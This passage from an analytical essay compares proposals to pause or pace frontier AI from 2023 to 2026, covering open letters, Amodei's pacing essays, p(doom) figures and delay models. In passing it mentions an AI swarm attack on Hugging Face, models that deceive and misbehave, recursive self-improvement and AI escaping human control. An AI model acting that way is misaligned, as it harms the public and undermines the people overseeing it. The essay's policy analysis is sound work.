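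Nobody from OpenAI had signed FLI's letter in 2023. This time about 350 of its employees signed within a day, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to a count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed too, including Amodei. Sutskever, who now runs his own lab, and Meta AI's chief scientist also signed. The list later grew to 1,386 names.

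OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so fast that the world would need to pace it. FLI had answered the same phrase with "That point is now" more than three years earlier.

The signatories disagreed about how much slowing they might eventually want. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague of his signed while promising to fight against pausing forever. FLI had left the end of its pause ambiguous, whereas the 2026 letter put off the whole decision. Mowshowitz thought this was right, because people could support preparing to act without agreeing on whether it was time. He preferred "pace" to "pause" or "shutdown" for the same reason.

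Soares, who had signed the 2023 letter, was less pleased. He went through the new letter clause by clause and called it decent "by the standards of 2024". He welcomed its frankness about automated research and its admission that society might need to buy time. But he called "pace" a weasel word and thought that security measures would be useless once AI was really improving itself. He wrote that the letter should have asked for an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but expected that far fewer people would have signed a letter containing the word "stop".

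One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that the letter would achieve much. The reader argued that employees can put pressure on their own managers, but that the US government was not inclined to give international bodies a say over a key military technology. The reader also noted that physicists who opposed the nuclear weapons they had built had little influence.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei went further, writing that labs had to slow down now. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* linked his essay to Jacob Coxon's resignation a few days earlier. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of "gambling with our lives".

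Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons of his own. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet.

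He proposed three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks, and Anthropic would begin at once without waiting for the others. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

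Amodei also thought a pause had made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he didn't see what alignment researchers would have done with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two now, when models do misbehave in interesting ways, could greatly reduce the risk.

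This is a good argument about alignment research, but FLI also wanted the time for governance, and none of the monitoring and auditing in its April 2023 paper required a model capable of deception. In July 2026 Amodei signed a letter saying that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down. A pause in 2023 might not have produced those tools, but people could certainly have started work on them.

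Altman and Musk said within a day that they agreed with Amodei, and Hassabis also supported him. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, was the most prominent opponent of the plan, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He wanted product liability to discipline the companies, rather than a system of government approval. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks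 paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

Sacks was right that a company that believes it is moving dangerously fast can act without a law. But a lab that slows down alone mostly falls behind the others, which is why Tegmark, Yudkowsky and the lab employees all wanted coordination. Liability also works only after the harm, and only if courts are still functioning.

### Five principles and fourteen days

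In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible American law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The first two are close to what FLI had recommended in April 2023. Amodei still rejected "stopping or pausing AI development" as infeasible and undesirable. He thought that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that the benefits were great, and that AI could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

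The most original part is the speed limit, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The fifth principle would let the government block models that reach certain capability levels if safety and security have not improved to match.

FLI had wanted companies to pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei would hold companies responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care. But he also wanted regulation, and he wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

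| Proposal | What triggers it | How long it lasts | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Nothing further; labs stop at once | At least six months | Labs, or governments if labs don't act | Safety protocols that meet a strict standard |
| Yudkowsky's op-ed, March 2023 | Nothing further; everyone stops at once | Indefinitely | Governments, with airstrikes if necessary | No stated test |
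| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | A later decision that AI is accelerating too fast | Not stated | Not stated; the US would support work on the tools | Not stated |
| Amodei's speed limit, November 2026 | A significantly more capable new model | 60 to 90 days per model, or longer | A US government agency | The end of the waiting period |

Both 2023 demands would have taken effect immediately, whereas the 2026 proposals would take effect only after something else happened. Labs could also train and sell new models during Amodei's waiting period.

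Anthropic adopted a small pause of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed a large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), so investors evidently didn't expect these steps to cost it much.

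Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how long such measures would delay AI progress, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Applying the 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, kept up throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland thought the last figure slightly too low.

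FLI wanted labs to stop their largest training runs while most other research continued. Anthropic is now doing the same on a small scale. If Lifland is roughly right, research that continues during the stop makes up nearly all the lost time, so a pause designed like the one in 2023 would achieve much less today. It would still achieve more than Anthropic's, because it would last longer and bind every lab.

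Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research and development itself as soon as possible. The pause would show that the United States is serious and give it time to negotiate a long slowdown with China, for which Lifland names MIRI's treaty as one possible model. If China refused, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would last.

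The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was blunter. After the September essay, he compared Amodei to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50 when he needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström decided that he had been too generous and changed the proposed speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

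## Do different risk estimates explain the different demands?

Different risk estimates only partly explain the different demands. Yudkowsky asked for a shutdown backed by airstrikes largely because he thought extinction was nearly certain. But a belief that extinction was unlikely doesn't explain well why the letter's signatories asked for only a short pause. Many of them weren't worried about extinction at all, and the president of the institute that wrote the letter later gave an estimate almost as high as Yudkowsky's.

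### Why experts signed

In spring 2023 two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signatories why they had signed, for a course paper titled *Why They're Worried* (2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early ones at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person or on a call.

Almost none of these signatories had expected a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic worries. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", but he valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, but he expected the letter to have a public impact.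 One signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Most worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, weapons and the power of a few companies. They hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down and to get the attention of regulators and the public.

The measures they wanted didn't match how much they feared extinction either. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us", yet he was one of three people who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. James Koppel, a software researcher, worried mainly about extinction. He argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI, and he thought nothing beyond GPT-4 was safe to develop. So someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still make a demand close to Yudkowsky's, if they consider it bad enough.

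The answers from 37 volunteers are enough to show that the signatories did not all share one view of the risk. But so few people can't represent some 30,000 signatories, and those who answered may have been unusually keen to explain their reservations.

### The estimates

People in the field call their estimate of the risk p(doom). Some use it for the probability of human extinction alone, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Geoffrey Hinton gives a figure himself, but says that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

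Yudkowsky's best-known figure comes from Kevin Roose's New York Times profile of September 2025, reprinted in DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. When they first met, Yudkowsky told Roose there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. In a later conversation, he told Roose, "Stop making up these numbers." His book with Soares instead makes the conditional claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like today's. The 99.5% therefore seems to combine two judgments, that such an AI would kill everyone and that nobody will stop it from being built.

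The Guardian's May 2025 article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reported that Tegmark, FLI's president, put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. He and three of his students wanted AI companies to calculate the chance that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. They called this chance the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million.

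Tegmark gave his figure two years after the letter, and he may have been less pessimistic in 2023. But even then, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth while asking only for a pause on larger models. In support, it cited the fact that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction. A 10% risk is enough to justify a pause, and far more people believe in a 10% risk than in a 90% one.

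| Person | Stated risk | Of what | What they have backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 99.5%, at an unstated date before September 2025 | AI killing the person he was talking to | Worldwide shutdown |
| Tegmark | 90%, May 2025 | Highly advanced AI posing an existential threat | FLI's pause, then its prohibition |
| Musk | About 20%, reported in September 2026 | "Doom", not defined further | The pause in 2023, pacing in 2026 |
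| Amodei | 10–25%, reported in September 2026 | A catastrophic outcome | Pacing |
| Hinton | 10–20%, reported in September 2026 | "Doom", not defined further | FLI's prohibition |

Musk, Amodei and Hinton give nearly the same odds of doom, but their demands range from slowing down a little to banning superintelligence. A person's estimate is a better guide to their demands when it is very high or very low. LeCun, who thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", opposed the pause from the start.

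### How long is it worth waiting?

A small calculation helps to show how people with the same estimate can want very different delays. The numbers are only an illustration.

Let p be the probability that superintelligence would cause extinction if somebody launched it today. Suppose safety research steadily reduces this risk to p·e^(−t/τ) after t years, where τ is the number of years it takes to remove about 63% of the risk. Waiting also does harm, because people keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured, and other dangers remain. Assume the harm from each year of delay, c, is as bad as a one-percentage-point chance of extinction, so c = 0.01.

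The best time to launch is when another year of research would reduce the risk by just enough to offset the loss from waiting that year. That gives a wait of τ·ln(p/(cτ)) years, or no wait if p is below cτ.

| Risk today | Fast safety research (τ = 1) | Slow safety research (τ = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 years | No wait |
| 95% | 4.6 years | About 35 years |

An optimist and a pessimist disagree about the length of a pause by only a little over two years if safety research is fast, but by decades if it is slow. The first year of slow research removes about three points from a 95% risk, well over the one point lost by waiting, but only a third of a point from a 10% risk. The speed of safety research therefore matters as much as the risk itself. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about both, and suggested in the op-ed that safety could take 30 years or more.

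The harm from delay matters just as much. If that harm is a tenth as large, the person who estimates a 10% risk and expects slow research should wait 36 years, about as long as the pessimist in the table.

Under the formula, the best moment to launch also comes when the risk has fallen to cτ, whatever it was at the start. If research is slow, cτ is 30%, so the pessimist would wait 35 years and then launch with a 30% chance of extinction, which few people would accept. The letter's strict standard, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", instead sets a level of safety that must be reached regardless of what is lost by waiting. If that level is a 1% risk and research is slow, a person who starts at 10% would have to wait 69 years and a person who starts at 95% would have to wait 137, so both would effectively be asking for an indefinite stop.

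### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom models the same trade-off much more fully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising that average to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

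Bostrom then models a delay during which research removes a fixed share of the risk each year. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if research removes 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 15.5 years for a starting risk of 95%. If research halves the risk each year, the best waits for the same starting risks are 2.6 and 4.8 years. At that rate, even someone who puts the starting risk at 99%, close to Yudkowsky's figure, should wait only 4.9 years. But if research makes no progress, that person should never launch.

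These results depend on how much people value the distant future. With a 50% risk and no research progress, launching immediately is best in the basic model. But if people value each year of life 3% less than the one before, it is best never to launch, because the extra centuries count for much less.

The tolerance for very high risks comes mostly from counting only people who are already alive. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but notes that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), weighed the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the continuing risk of other disasters. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that people who cared mainly about their own survival should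 accept a higher risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) likewise concluded that delay tends to help when the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, which a safe superintelligence could reduce.

Häggström strongly disagreed with Bostrom, and in *Full speed ahead* he called it "abhorrent" to argue for faster AI in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less time to wait. But Häggström, who was 58, was more worried that AI would kill him before he turned 65.

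### What the formulas leave out

Both calculations so far treat a year of safety research as equally useful whenever it happens. Bostrom doubts this. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after somebody has built an AI that could become dangerous but before anyone has deployed it widely, because researchers can then test the real system. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years. For a similar reason, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early.

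*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) agrees that stronger models can make safety research more productive, and adds that knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. But waiting for those models leaves people less protected from the dangers that come before them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a lab pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety, which makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. A pause can speed up safety research as well as allow more time for it, but only if the lab moves its resources to safety.

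The formulas also assume that one decision-maker controls the launch date. But a lab that plans to wait 35 years gains little if a rival launches after two, and countries that sign a treaty may cheat. Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. It could push AI work into secret or military programmes, or let better chips and algorithms accumulate, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early could also make people less willing to stop later. He thinks the least dangerous pause is one in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, since it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says this lead is now only a few months. He also says his calculations don't by themselves support any particular policy.

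### Does risking a war require near-certainty?

Someone could plausibly accept Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb a rogue data centre without being nearly certain of extinction. Suppose that enforcing a shutdown would halve the risk from AI. A person who puts the risk at 99% would expect enforcement to lower it by 49.5 percentage points, and a person who puts it at 10% would still expect a reduction of 5 points.

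If a major war would be 0.3 times as bad as extinction, the second person should accept enforcement as long as it adds less than a 17% chance of war (0.05 divided by 0.3). The first should accept it even if it made war certain. Near-certainty of extinction makes a person willing to risk far more, but somebody with a 10% estimate could still reasonably accept a substantial risk of war.

This reasoning depends on enforcement working. If enforcement cuts the risk by only a tenth, the person who puts the risk at 10% should accept only about a 3% added chance of war, and the person who puts it at 99% should accept 33%. If the threat led its target to speed up AI research, as one critic of the op-ed expected, it would increase the risk from AI. A higher estimate of that risk would then be a stronger reason not to make the threat.

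Milder measures also change the calculation. If chip controls would already save four of the second person's five points, the threat of bombing adds only one, which justifies accepting about a 3% chance of war. A critic of the strike clause therefore needs to address what the threat would achieve and whether something less dangerous could achieve most of it, not just argue that Yudkowsky is too sure of himself.

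### MacAskill and Grace

The philosopher William MacAskill puts the existential risk from AI at 1–10%. After Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, he argued for an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little. He wants governments to monitor compute, and he thinks the option to slow AI down later will be extremely valuable. But he leaned slightly towards thinking faster progress was good for the time being, partly because society would wake up to AI sooner.

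MacAskill feared that the book would draw people away from easier measures, or lead them to give up because a ban lasting decades would never happen. He recalled talking to someone who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person had come to equate AI safety with stopping AI, and was annoyed to keep hearing an idea that seemed so dumb. MacAskill guessed that the TIME op-ed was a big factor. This is only one conversation, but people in the field had predicted this kind of damage in 2023.

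He also said he knew nobody who put the chance of ruin at 10% and thought that only a global moratorium could reduce it. That position is coherent, and Koppel's was close to it. One critic told MacAskill that his easier measures would not bring the risk below 50%, so they weren't really wins. The two disagreed about both the danger and what those measures could achieve. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI cared much more about whether people thought governments should be able to slow or halt AI than about whether they put the risk at 20–50% or near certainty.

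Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, had defended slowing AI down three months before the letter. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she had no strong view on whether anyone should do it, but thought the first guess should be a strong "probably". She was not certain of doom either. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she discussed reasons to doubt that superhuman AI would pursue goals strongly, or that its goals would be bad for people.

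Her main complaint was that people who worried about extinction applied a double standard. They were willing to spend decades trying to design a safe superintelligence, but dismissed the idea of persuading others not to build a dangerous one as hopeless. As FLI would in its letter, she pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as nuclear power. They do this without a world government, through laws, professional norms and individual refusals. She also thought people were wrong to treat a temporary delay as worthless.

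In one of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. The ban is good evidence that governments can stop research for decades, but it also supports Bostrom's point that people may die during the wait.

### Coalitions, feasibility and trust

Koppel told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter was meant to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground". That explains how he and Vardi could sign the same text, and how Tegmark could support a modest request while fearing catastrophe. Six months was the length that a broad coalition would accept, so it is poor evidence of how long any one signatory wanted to pause.

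Yudkowsky didn't try to build that kind of coalition. As Albergotti observed, Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer slower AI development as an option, and they think even Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, should shut down. Yudkowsky asked for what he thought was necessary, although he didn't expect to get it. Roose, who puts the risk at 5–10%, sees essentially no chance of stopping AI through treaties and strict controls on chips. A higher risk estimate might make him wish for a treaty without making one seem more likely. Amodei also rejects a halt partly because he considers it infeasible.

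The signatories disagreed about governments too. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston University, thought governments generally understood technology only as a source of tax revenue. Phillip Isola of MIT was encouraged by how quickly the Biden administration was moving. "They'll probably mess it up, but it's better than ignoring it," he said. Views of governments matter much more for a shutdown than for a pause, because a few labs could have begun the pause by themselves, while a shutdown requires governments to track every GPU and decide when to go to war. Bostrom worries that the system for enforcing a worldwide ban could lead towards a totalitarian state. Somebody who shares that fear might reject Yudkowsky's plan even if they think the risk from AI is very high.
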